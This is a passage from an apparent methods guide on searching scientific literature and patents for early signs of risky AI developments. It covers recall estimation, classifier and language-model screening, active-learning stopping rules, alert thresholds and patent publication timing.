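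Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of company documents for evidence. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example of a search that returned 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not return, so its true recall was 25%. Estimates based on reading 100 returned and 100 unreturned documents would average 31%. About one such sample in 20 would contain no missed documents and suggest perfect recall. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search this way have an incentive to read fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed one. Reporting a confidence interval removes much of that incentive, because a small sample produces a wide interval.

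### Estimating what a search missed

An analyst can list papers that the search ought to find and count how many it does find, instead of reading thousands of random records. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* describes such a test, in which researchers mapping that literature used 30 articles they considered important. Their query found 25 in Web of Science and missed two that were in the database. The other three were not in the database. Better keywords can fix only the first kind of miss. Adding Scopus and Google Scholar raised the total to 29. However, the researchers had revised the query until it found these articles, so 29 out of 30 is not an independent estimate of recall.

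Published reviews can supply lists of relevant studies that somebody else chose. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* reports that the main database searches for nine medical reviews found 256 (85%) of the 302 studies the reviews included. The share ranged from 60% to 100% across the reviews. One search missed 14 of 51 studies even though all 14 were in the databases it covered.

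Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used the reference lists of surveys in a similar way. They had built collections of AI papers by following citations from about 20 landmark papers in each area. For AI that writes computer code, their collection contained 92.9% of 718 relevant references from the surveys, while a collection based on a database's "code generation" keyword contained only 17.8%. The test probably favours citation searching, because somebody has cited every paper on the list, but the gap is very large. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that much of the work an area builds on doesn't use the area's name. For automated research, the area closest to self-improving AI, the citation collection contained only 79% of 457 references. Many of these references were from 2026, and citation searching could easily miss new preprints that nobody had cited yet.

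People tend to list famous papers, which are the easiest to find. A random sample of relevant records would be much better evidence, and it could be small. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calculates that if a search finds all of nine randomly chosen relevant documents, its recall is at least 70% with 95% confidence. A search with lower recall would find all nine less than 5% of the time, since 0.7⁹ is about 4%. But if 0.4% of a collection is relevant, somebody would have to read about 2,250 random records to find nine.

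Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed records by comparing two searches. Epidemiologists use it to check whether disease registers are complete, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to literature searches. Suppose a keyword query finds 60 relevant papers, a citation search finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The query found 30 of the citation search's 50 papers, so its recall is about 60%. If 60 papers are 60% of the total, there are about 100. In general:

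Estimated total = papers in first search × papers in second search / papers in both

The two searches found 80 different papers between them, so about 20 are still missing.

Estimating the number of relevant papers from the overlap between two searches only works if the searches are independent, so that a paper found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both searches easily find well-known papers and tend to miss obscure ones, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Keyword and citation searches at least miss papers for different reasons, but two language models reading the same abstracts may miss them for the same reasons.

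Figures from *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) show how the formula can mislead. Two models searched 36,494 papers for research on language technology for Africa. GPT-4.1-mini selected 1,630 and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 2,281, with 1,569 in common. The formula gives a total of about 2,370 relevant papers, only 28 more than the models selected between them. But when people checked Gemini's 2,281 papers, they confirmed only 1,902. The formula had counted papers that both models selected by mistake, so both lists need checking by hand before it is applied. Even then, both models would probably miss a paper whose abstract never mentions Africa or an African language, and the formula would not reveal the omission.

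The analyst can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. Among the million unreturned records, perhaps 10,000 match a broader query or cite a known paper. The analyst reads 1,000 of these and finds 20 relevant, which suggests 200 in the group. They use their remaining 2,000 readings on the other 990,000 records and find none relevant. The best estimate of recall is now 300/500, or 60%. This is much more informative than "somewhere between 23% and 100%", and the 20 missed papers can suggest new search terms. However, by the rule of three, the other 990,000 records could still hold up to 1,485 relevant papers, which would reduce recall to about 15%.

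### Classifiers trained on arXiv's subject labels

Hand labelling is slow, so researchers have looked for labels that already exist. Authors who post a paper on arXiv choose one or more subject categories, and editors review their choices. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) used these categories as labels. It counted a paper as AI if it was in any of six categories: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems or robotics. Of just over a million papers from 2010 to 2019, about 107,000 counted as AI.

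They kept back a tenth of the papers for testing and trained SciBERT, an early language model for scientific text, to predict the categories from titles and abstracts. Separate models for three subjects had F1 scores of 0.86 for language, 0.84 for computer vision and 0.75 for robotics. They compared a single model for all six subjects with two keyword methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
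|---|---|---|---|
| Query with 100 keywords | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Model using 797 weighted keywords, adapted from Elsevier | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SciBERT, all six subjects | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

This was a major improvement, and the SciBERT model didn't need experts to choose terms. The comparison somewhat favours SciBERT, though, because it had learned from the same kind of labels that the test used, while CSET had chosen the 100 keywords to find AI papers in several databases.

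Dunham and colleagues also tested the keywords year by year. F1 was 0.61 for papers from 2019, when CSET wrote the list, but 0.35 for papers from 2010. AI papers were much rarer on arXiv in 2010, which lowers precision even if a query works equally well. But recall was also lower for 2010 papers, at 27% compared with 49% for 2019, and rarity alone cannot explain that. The list evidently matched the vocabulary of 2019 better than that of 2010.

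In 2023, Schoeberl and colleagues at CSET compared the four methods whose differing counts appeared earlier. They tested each method against arXiv's labels and on about 88,000 papers from 13 leading conferences. Nearly all of those papers should count as AI.

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | F1 on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword query | 79% | 62% | 69% | 50% |
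| Topic scores | 80% | 64% | 71% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv labels | 89% | 87% | 88% | 81% |

The keyword query missed half the papers from the field's leading conferences. The classifier did best, but it had an advantage in both tests because its training data included many of the conference papers. The clusters also depended on the classifier, because CSET had used an older version of it to decide which clusters were about AI.

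The conference labels also contain mistakes. One paper that the classifier "missed" measured sales on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, and was in the test only because the World Wide Web conference had accepted it. An analyst should read some of the apparent errors before concluding that a search has failed.

The keyword query's F1 on arXiv had risen from 55% to 69% since 2020, although CSET had added only a few English terms. Most of the increase presumably came from changes in the test papers. The number of AI papers on arXiv had more than doubled, and the newer ones used more of the words on the list. A score depends on the collection searched as well as the query, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

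### What newer language models achieve

An analyst can describe the topic to a modern language model in ordinary words instead of training a classifier on thousands of examples. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models used this way had high recall, but usually about one in six of their selections was wrong.

| Test | Labels used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using AI as a method (Castro-Torres and colleagues) | People | 83–86% | 96–98% |
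| African language technology, Gemini's selections (*The Rise of AfricaNLP*) | People | 83% | Not measured |

A model can also label records to train a smaller classifier. In *DeepInnovation AI*, Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label patents as AI or not, then trained a smaller model on those labels. On machine-labelled patents, the small model had a precision of 96% and a recall of 97%. On 6,000 patents labelled by people, its recall was 99%, but its precision was only 81%. The first test mostly measured how closely the small model matched GPT-4, so it could not reveal GPT-4's own errors.

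*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* tests keywords against a language model's reading of the full text. For papers that relied on supercomputers, the keywords had a precision of 79% and a recall of 62%. These figures measure agreement between the two methods, and would be true precision and recall only if the model made no mistakes.

The way researchers choose the test records can also make recall look too high. For *BioMedJImpact*, labellers read 50 articles that the model had marked as AI and 50 that it had not. Suppose that in a similar sample, 45 of the marked articles and 1 of the unmarked ones were relevant. Recall in the sample would be 45/46, or 98%. But if the model had marked only 500 of the 10,000 articles in the whole collection, it would have found about 450 relevant articles and missed about 190 (2% of the other 9,500). Its real recall would be about 70%.

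Giving each group its proper weight, as in the calculation above, solves this. Castro-Torres and colleagues also chose similar numbers of abstracts from each of the model's categories, including a third from papers it had marked as using AI. Unless their recall of 96–98% is weighted to allow for this, the model probably missed much more than 2–4% of the AI papers in the full collection.

### What the labels can hide

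If labels are systematically wrong or missing, a search can repeat the errors and still get a perfect score. *DeepDiveAI* (2024) notes that relying on papers labelled "AI" can miss work that combines AI with other fields. Suppose a paper about an agent that rewrites its own code is listed on arXiv only under software engineering. When tested against arXiv's labels, a classifier that correctly selects this paper scores lower than one that misses it. arXiv also has no category for self-improving AI, so its labels can't be used to test a search for that subject.

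Another common mistake is to label only what the query found. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) describes a study of software engineering research that used keywords to select 2,009 papers as possibly about AI. The researchers examined all of them and removed only 67 that mentioned AI in passing and three that were not papers, so the keywords had high precision. But they counted the remaining 2,851 papers as non-AI, and the method did not include checking a sample of those the keywords had rejected. In a collection this small, reading 300 rejected papers and finding none about AI would have limited the misses to about 28.

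Labels based on abstracts can also miss what authors mention only in the main text. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a model on the abstracts and full text of about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*. It identified 2.1% of the articles as using AI from their abstracts and 7.6% from their full text. They did not check the full-text results for false positives, so the true figure may be lower, but the abstracts clearly left out many uses of AI. A search could have perfect recall against labels made from abstracts and still miss most of the papers that use AI.

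A good score on one database may not carry over to another either. Dunham and colleagues wanted to use their classifier on 38.6 million publications from other sources, but they had no correct labels for them, so they could only check that the results looked plausible. The classifier marked 71% of the publications that Microsoft's database classed as machine learning, and 1% of those classed as biology. They did not apply it to medicine, chemistry, business and eight other fields that are rare on arXiv. About half the articles in CSET's merged corpus now have no abstract, so a classifier tested on titles and abstracts may have to classify them by title alone.

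Language is a bigger obstacle, because about 99% of the arXiv papers in CSET's test were in English. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese text, but they did not test the Chinese keywords. Their advice is sensible given the tools they had, but the 62% recall of the English keywords may not apply to the Chinese ones. An analyst watching Chinese research needs a sample of Chinese records labelled by people who read Chinese.

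Labelled samples go out of date as researchers change the words they use. An unchanged search will always get the same score on an old sample, so an analyst should label a few hundred new records every few months, including some that the search rejected. They should also keep the old sample for comparison. If recall falls only on the new records, the field's vocabulary has probably changed, but if it falls on both, somebody has probably broken the query.

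### Relevance is not evidence of danger

Most labelled samples record what a paper is about, so a search can pass every test in this section without showing whether a danger is growing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety research, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. More funding could explain this increase even if the danger had not changed.

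A safety label can exclude the papers an analyst most needs to see. Under ETO's definition, research that only makes AI systems more accurate or efficient probably does not count as safety research. A laboratory could describe a system that improves its own training and never mention safety, and a labeller following the rules might correctly mark the paper irrelevant. The definition would, however, include an ordinary study of how to stop image-recognition software from making mistakes in fog.

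To test a search for warnings, people would have to label the evidence as well as the topic. They could record what the system did, what the authors compared it with, and whether anyone else had repeated the result. These labels take longer to make because an abstract rarely contains all of this, and the labellers need to understand the experiments.

There are also very few examples to learn from. Only four of the 173 papers on recursive self-improvement claimed a better improvement procedure and supported the claim with a fair comparison. Suppose these four were a random sample of all such papers, and a new query found all four. The analyst could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the query finds at least 47% of such papers.

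## Handling the flood of irrelevant results

Suppose a database holds a million records, and 100 of them concern self-improving AI. A query with 90% recall returns 90 of the 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also returns 1% of the 999,900 irrelevant records, or 9,999. The analyst now has 10,089 records, and fewer than 1% of them are relevant.

Even a decent query like this one returns mostly irrelevant results, because irrelevant records outnumber relevant ones by about 10,000 to 1. If the query wrongly returns just 1% of the irrelevant records, they far outnumber the relevant results. Finding every relevant record would only raise precision from 0.9% to 1%. For half of the results to be relevant, the query would have to exclude about 99.99% of irrelevant records (its specificity).

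*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports that people in an earlier experiment took about 89 seconds to screen each paper. At that speed, one person would need about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to screen 10,089 records.

The usual remedy is staged screening, in which each stage passes fewer records to the next. A second screen with 90% recall and 98% specificity would keep 81 of the 90 relevant records and about 200 of the 9,999 irrelevant ones.

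| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole database | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| After the query | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| After the second screen | 81 | about 200 | about 281 | 29% |

A person could read the remaining records in about seven hours. However, the screen misses nine relevant records, in addition to the ten that the query missed. Another screen with 90% recall would leave about 73 relevant records.

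### When both screens make the same mistakes

This calculation optimistically assumes that the screens err independently, so that an error by the query on a record does not make an error by the second screen more likely. Most records in a large database are easy to reject, such as a paper on crop disease in a search for self-improving AI. But the 9,999 irrelevant records have already passed the query, and many will resemble relevant ones. If the second screen wrongly keeps 20% of them instead of 2%, the analyst has about 2,000 irrelevant records to read, and precision is only 4%. In the worst case, it keeps them all. This could happen even if its specificity across the whole database is 98%, because it would then wrongly keep nearly 20,000 of the 999,900 irrelevant records, which could include all 9,999. The analyst should therefore measure the second screen's specificity on records that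 the query returned.

Mistakes about relevant records do less harm here when the query and the second screen share them. If the screen tends to miss the same relevant papers as the query, the query has already dropped those papers, so the screen will remove fewer than nine of the remaining 90.

The analyst could instead run both screens on the whole database and keep any record that either one selects. If the screens' errors were independent, this would find 99 of the 100 relevant records but return nearly 30,000 in total. If both screens missed the same ten relevant records, it would find only 90. Two language models may well miss the same records. Huotala and colleagues found that models mostly agreed about which papers to keep, and that results varied more between reviews than between models. Some of that agreement only reflects how many papers were easy to reject, but it is still a reason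 not to treat a second model as an independent check.

### Duplicates, exclusions and ranking

Removing duplicates can lose information, because the copies sometimes differ. A preprint and the journal article that follows it may report different results, and an analyst who keeps only the article will have the wrong date for the first sign of the work. It is better to group the versions and keep the earliest date. Screening can also miss duplicates. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), a test of language models built from a real literature review, reports 12 duplicates among 900 papers that had passed two rounds of screening.

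Excluding whole types of document saves more reading but can lose relevant records. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) left out blogs, websites and newspapers, which was reasonable because it examined how academics describe large-scale risks from AI. An analyst watching AI companies would miss some of the most direct evidence by excluding the same sources.

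Uuk and colleagues also tested two versions of their query. One accepted records with words such as "catastrophic" and "risk" anywhere in them, and the other mostly required whole phrases such as "catastrophic risk". Judging by titles alone, they found 13.4% of the results relevant with separate words and 24.8% with phrases. They chose the phrase version, which nearly halved the number of results to screen for each relevant paper. However, it can miss a paper on "risks that could be catastrophic", and the test did not measure how many such papers there were. The phrase query found 1,781 documents, of which 86 remained after screening.

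Ranking puts the records most likely to be relevant at the top without removing any, but readers who stop before the end miss the rest. A bad ranking can therefore do as much damage as a bad exclusion. Uuk and colleagues sorted their test results by date because the databases do not disclose how they calculate "relevance". Ranking by citations would put new papers last, and CSET's point score for choosing which authors to look up had some of the same bias.

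### Software that learns from each decision

In active learning, software re-sorts the unread records as the reader works. The reader first labels a small batch as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words or meanings go with the "relevant" label, scores the unread records, and shows the reader those with the highest scores. It then learns from the new labels and sorts again. If this works well, most of the relevant records turn up early and the reader can leave the remaining records unread.

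Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The AI Risk Repository* to collect existing classifications of AI risks. Their MIT-led project maintains a public database of 1,725 risks. In April 2024 they searched Scopus and seven preprint collections for records that mentioned AI and contained both a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm".

| Stage | Records |
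|---|---|
| Found in databases | 13,171 |
| Found through citations and early advice from experts | 4,192 |
| Unique records from both | 17,288 |
| Titles and abstracts screened | 7,945 |
| Left unread when screening stopped | 9,343 |
| Read in full | 91 |
| Included | 43 |

Two people did the active learning separately, using a free program called ASReview. They first judged the same 23 articles to check that they understood the criteria in the same way, and agreed on 21. Between them they then labelled 264 random records to train the software. They planned to stop only when four conditions were all true:

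1. The software had shown them every one of a few key papers that they already knew.
2. They had screened at least twice as many records as they estimated to be relevant.
3. They had screened more than 10% of the collection.
4. The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

They met every condition except the one about key papers. The software had brought up three of the four but placed the fourth several thousand records further down, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug. They switched to a different model, which compared the meaning of texts instead of counting words, and both readers found the missing paper within its first two suggestions. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. They then used the original model to recheck the records they had rejected, again stopping after 50 irrelevant ones in a row.

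The known papers were clearly the most useful part of this rule, because the other three conditions would have let the team stop before finding a key paper. Changing the model also takes little effort and helps guard against missed papers, since a paper that one model ranks low may rank near the top with another.

How much the team missed is harder to estimate. The stopping rule is designed to reach 95% recall, but only 21 of the 43 included documents came from the database search. Another 13 came from citations and 9 from experts. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified. Some of the 31 were probably too new for the original search, and others may never have been in the databases. Nobody has read the 9,343 remaining records, so the number of relevant documents lost to the stopping rule is unknown.

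### Deciding when to stop

Many reviewers use only the last of those four conditions and stop after a run of irrelevant records. This is dangerous for a rare subject. If 1% of the unread records are relevant and they appear in random order, the chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) simulated this rule in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, using past reviews in which the relevant records were already known. It saved 41% of the reading on average, but missed its target of 95% recall in 39% of cases. They also criticised a rule under which the reader estimates the number of relevant records from a random sample and stops after finding 95% of that number. In their example, 500 of 20,000 records are relevant and the sample contains 1,000 records. Nearly half the time, the estimate is so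 low that the reader stops too early. In another 29% of cases, it is so high that the reader never reaches the target and has to read everything.

Their alternative is a statistical test. Suppose the analyst applies active learning to the 10,089 records from the query, reads 2,000 and finds 86 relevant records. If the unread records included four more, recall would be 86/90, or 95.6%, but with five more it would be 86/91, or 94.5%. To claim 95% recall, the analyst therefore needs evidence that fewer than five relevant records remain unread.

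They now stop following the ranking and read the other 8,089 records in random order. If five were relevant, the probability of reading n of them and finding nothing would be about

(1 − n/8,089)⁵

This falls to 5% when n is about 3,650. If the analyst gets that far without finding anything, they can stop and report with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. They will have read about 5,650 records instead of 10,089. If they find a relevant record on the way, they have to recalculate and will probably read more. (The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a limited pile without putting anything back.)

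The guarantee covers only the records that the query returned. The query missed ten of the 100 relevant records in the database, so these 86 are 86% of the total. A guarantee for the whole database would require far more reading. After finding 95 of the 100, the analyst would have to read nearly 400,000 more randomly chosen records without finding another relevant one.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also applied the test to records the reader had already seen in ranked order, which requires no separate random sample. This version missed the target in about 1% of cases but saved only 17% of the reading. In one collection, the software had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers with 5,029 still unread. Recall was already above 95%, but confirming this meant ruling out three or more relevant papers among the 5,029, which takes a lot of reading.

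The method has since done well in a larger comparison. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods on 81 collections, and this was the only one that never stopped short of its recall target. With a 95% target, readers had to screen about a third of the records that remained after they had reached it. Rules that count irrelevant records in a row averaged only about 34% recall. One of the researchers had helped invent the method, but the team declared this and published its code.

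Repke and colleagues noticed that relevant records often stop appearing and then start again. They suspect that the software gets stuck on one kind of paper until it comes across another. This is worrying for early warning because papers on a new danger may be unlike those the reader has already marked. They reduced the problem by having readers label a larger random sample at the start.

However, they excluded many collections in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant, and early signals will usually be rarer than that. They also did not test combined rules like the one for the AI Risk Repository.

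The previous section's test with nine randomly chosen relevant records also works as a stopping rule. The analyst finds the nine records beforehand and keeps reviewing results until the software has brought up all of them. But nine records guarantee only 70% recall. By the formula in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), 95% recall takes about 60. If one record in 10,000 is relevant, finding 60 at random means reading about 600,000. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* points out that the rule is also sensitive to labelling errors. If a reader wrongly marks one record in the sample as relevant, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the search will then continue through almost all the records.

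Analysts should write down the rule they use to decide when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews that let software exclude records nobody had read, and 57 did not report when screening stopped.

### Screening with language models

Results from recent trials differ on how many relevant papers language models miss when they screen abstracts. Huotala and colleagues summarise the last four trials in this table, among others.

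| Trial | Recall | Irrelevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Zabaleta and Lin: combined votes of several open models | 95% to 100% | Precision 45% to 28% |
| Huotala and colleagues: nine models, 24 software engineering reviews | 51% on average, from 15% to 82% by review | Precision 55% on average |
| Health technology assessment (2026) | 100% | Specificity 86% to 93% |
| Medicine, best of 515 prompts (2026) | 72% | Specificity 66% |
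| Software engineering, GPT-4o, four reviews (2026) | 50% to 100% | Precision 31% to 76% |
| Diseases that spread from animals to people, GPT-4o (2025) | 95% | At least 70% less reading |

Zabaleta and Lin worked with 42,981 records from a search for papers on automating literature reviews. They labelled 2,000 by hand, of which 52 were relevant, and used part of this sample to compare 22 models. The best approach was to keep a record if enough of several models voted for it. With a low enough threshold, this missed no relevant records in the test and still cut the reading by about 90%. Accepting 98% recall instead of 100% raised precision from 28% to 41%.

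Perfect recall on so few relevant papers does not guarantee perfect recall elsewhere. When Zabaleta and Lin applied the vote to the other 40,981 records, it selected 4,165, and people confirmed that 1,767 of those were relevant. They then read 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two relevant ones. This suggests that the vote missed about 150 relevant papers, so its recall was about 92%. That estimate is very rough because it is based on only two papers, and the true figure could be anywhere from 77% to 98%. The result is still good, given that people had to check only about a tenth of the records.

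Huotala and colleagues found much worse results. On average, the models missed about half of the relevant papers, and in one review 85%. Eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did only marginally better than seven older ones on a smaller sample. Some of the original reviewers' criteria made the test harder because they depended on facts missing from abstracts, such as where the paper appeared. But when Huotala and colleagues removed such criteria and clarified others in seven difficult reviews, recall improved only slightly.

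The subject and the wording of the criteria therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Zabaleta and Lin found that models did considerably better when the instructions stated what to exclude as well as what to include. An analyst should test the model on their own labelled sample rather than rely on a recall figure from somebody else's trial.

Even an excellent model would let through too many irrelevant records if it were the only screen. With 93% specificity, the best in the health technology trial, it would keep about 70,000 irrelevant records out of a million. Applied only to the 10,089 records from the query, it would keep about 700, provided that those were no harder to classify than usual. Analysts therefore usually run a keyword query first, although this excludes relevant papers that lack the keywords.

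### A screen for dangerous biology

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used this combination to look for dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that somebody could also use to cause harm. They started with the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology.

A keyword filter searched for the names of biological agents, technical procedures and policy terms taken from official control lists. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. Sharma and colleagues gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, which scored each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered established categories of dual-use concern, three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five covered matters such as how much practical detail the abstract gave. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria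 in a different order each time, because the order can influence the scores. A paper was flagged if its average on any criterion was 3 or more.

Flagging a paper on any one of 17 criteria makes the screen sensitive, but it also gives a harmless paper 17 chances to be flagged by mistake. If each criterion wrongly flagged 2% of harmless papers, independently of the others, the screen would flag 29% of them. Repeating the scoring reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The runs were consistent enough for tentative conclusions on eight of the criteria.

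As controls, the model also scored 500 random papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 random papers from arXiv, which should nearly all be harmless. This is a good check for whether a model gives high scores to everything. It is less useful for measuring what the filter missed, because a low score could mean that the paper was harmless or that the model had missed the danger too. Biologists would have to read a sample of the rejected papers to measure what the filter missed. Sharma and colleagues had no large set of human judgements to compare with the scores, so the screen's precision and recall are unknown.

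### When readers get tired or disagree

People usually make the final decision, and they make mistakes too. A reader who has rejected 300 abstracts in a row may well start to skim. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns that the human decisions used to test screening software probably contain errors, because readers get tired and because they include too much.

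Fatigue can also undermine a stopping rule. Active learning puts most of the relevant records at the beginning, and the reader is most tired during the long irrelevant stretch at the end. If they overlook a relevant record there, the software counts it as irrelevant, which makes stopping look safer. The statistical test has the same weakness because it assumes that every label is correct.

An analyst can measure how often a reader misses relevant records by hiding some known ones in the pile and counting how many the reader catches. Shorter sessions and a second reader should both help. If two people each miss 10% of relevant records independently, both will miss only 1%, though a second reader doubles the total reading. Their misses may not be independent, however, because both may reject an ambiguous abstract for the same reason.

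A larger group can share the screening. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) let anyone help screen publications for a bibliography on risks that could kill at least 10 million people or end civilisation, including risks from AI. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the bibliography's first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 publications from a monthly Scopus search.

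At least two people judged 5,961 of the publications. They agreed 87% of the time, but mostly about what to leave out. At least one person marked 1,722 publications as relevant, but two or more people agreed on only 628. Requiring two votes would have cut the list by almost two-thirds. The bibliography kept every publication that at least one person had marked as relevant and listed those with the most support first. This is the better choice for early warning because the only reader who recognises a danger may be the one with the right expertise.

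### Setting an alert threshold

Screening software usually gives each record a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before a person reads the record. In principle, a record is worth reading if

chance that it is relevant × cost of missing a relevant record > cost of reading it

Suppose a reader earns $40 an hour and takes 89 seconds to read a record, which costs about $1. If missing a relevant record costs $200 on average, any record with more than a 0.5% chance of being relevant is worth reading. The 10,089 records from the query have an average chance of 0.9%, so they would be worth reading even without a second screen. But a reader with only 40 hours a month can get through about 1,600. The threshold then has to be set to keep only the 1,600 most promising records, and the calculation supports hiring another reader.

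A record that scores 0.7 does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being relevant. The analyst can estimate the actual chance by reading about 50 records from each range of scores and counting how many are relevant.

In the Cambridge bibliography, the returns from reading more publications diminish quickly. Shackelford and colleagues trained a neural network on the group's decisions, then used it to sort 2,758 publications that nobody had judged yet, offering three thresholds. The last column shows how many more publications somebody would have to read to find each additional relevant one when moving from the row above.

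| Setting | Recall | Publications to read | Probably relevant | Extra reading per extra relevant publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall | 50% | 243 | 122 | 2 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 696 | 233 | 4 |
| High recall | 96% | 1,258 | 305 | 8 |

On these estimates, the 1,500 publications below the lowest threshold would contain only about 13 more relevant ones, or one in every 115. A reader willing to read ten abstracts to find one relevant publication should choose the high-recall setting and stop there. The project's website, CSER's *Machine Learning*, advises users to choose a setting according to how much time they have and how much they mind missing a relevant publication.

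The harm from missing something is the hardest part to estimate. A search that misses one record may still find the same development through another. If a dangerous project leaves five records and the search has an independent 50% chance of finding each, there is a 97% chance that it finds at least one. But the first record gives the most lead time, and the chances are not independent if one research group wrote all five in the same unusual words. The analyst should therefore set a lower threshold for developments that are likely to leave only one or two records, or that would allow little time to act.

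The threshold for passing an alert to a decision-maker needs to be higher than the threshold for giving a record to a reader. Wintle and colleagues suggest a busy policymaker can give proper attention to perhaps 15 to 20 half-page summaries. In the Australian system that picked up the oyster virus, registered users promote important reports to the home page and demote irrelevant ones, and a wider audience gets a daily email of the important ones. The government receives at most about five briefings a week. The rejected reports stay in the database so the software can learn from them.

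Thresholds also need revising as the literature grows. Shackelford and colleagues found that the number of publications matching their keywords was rising faster than the number of relevant ones. An analyst who keeps the same score threshold will probably have more to read every year, while one who always reads the same number of records will miss a growing share of the relevant ones. In both cases the number of alerts can change even if the danger hasn't, so the analyst should record the threshold and how many records people read.

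## What patents add

Patent applicants must explain how their inventions work, so a company that publishes few research papers may still reveal some of its methods in its patents. However, applications usually become public 18 months after filing, and some of the most important AI companies file very few.

### The parts of a patent

Suppose a company applies for a patent on a warehouse robot that learns new tasks by watching people work. These are the parts of the application most useful to a searcher.

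| Part | What it contains | Why a searcher wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Numbered statements of exactly what the company wants to stop others from copying | They show what the company considers new |
| Description | How the robot works, usually with drawings and examples | It has the most technical detail and often lists possible uses |
| Classification codes | Codes from a hierarchy in which, for example, G is physics and G06 is computing | They find similar inventions in any language |
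| Applicant | The company, or one of its subsidiaries | It leads to the company's other patents |
| Priority date | The earliest filing date that the application relies on | It is closer to the date of the invention than the publication date |
| Family | All the applications for the same invention in different countries | It prevents double counting |
| Citations | Earlier patents and papers that the applicant or the patent office's examiner listed | They connect the invention to research |

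Companies often word their claims vaguely, because a vague claim may cover more of their rivals' products. Gong and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to label patents, name "strategically ambiguous expressions" in claims as one of the main obstacles to classifying patents. A patent's description is usually clearer but long, and many descriptions mention machine learning only in passing. Searching descriptions will therefore find more of the relevant patents, but also many more irrelevant ones.

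Missing data and subsidiaries also complicate searches by applicant. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) links AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 to the companies behind them, but its company database had no applicant for about 17% of the patents. The study also had to look up parent companies, since a patent from an American company's European subsidiary would otherwise count as European.

The size of a patent family roughly indicates how much an applicant values the invention, because filing in each extra country costs money. According to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, an update from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 had come out in two or more jurisdictions. Some of the rest were too new to have appeared in a second one. Chinese applicants also file mostly at home, so an analyst who kept only international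 families would lose most of the Chinese ones.

### The 18-month wait and its exceptions

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must publish a patent application promptly after 18 months from its priority date, though the applicant can ask for earlier publication. *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, reproduces the law. The European Patent Office (EPO) has the same rule, according to its *Publication of application*. The published European document contains the description, claims, drawings and abstract, plus the examiners' search report if it is ready, according to the EPO's *European Patent Guide*.

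Some US applications stay unpublished for longer. The office does not publish provisional applications, which companies use to secure an early date before they file a full application. If the company later relies on that date, the 18 months start then. If it withdraws a full application early enough, the office never publishes it.

An applicant can also ask the USPTO not to publish its application, in which case the public can normally see it only if the office grants a patent. The applicant must make this request when it files, and must certify that it has not applied and will not apply for a patent on the same invention anywhere that publishes applications after 18 months. A company that wants protection in Europe as well as the United States therefore cannot use this option. USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* makes clear that a company also cannot use it while undecided about filing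 abroad. If the company later decides to file abroad, it must tell the office within 45 days of that filing or lose the US application.

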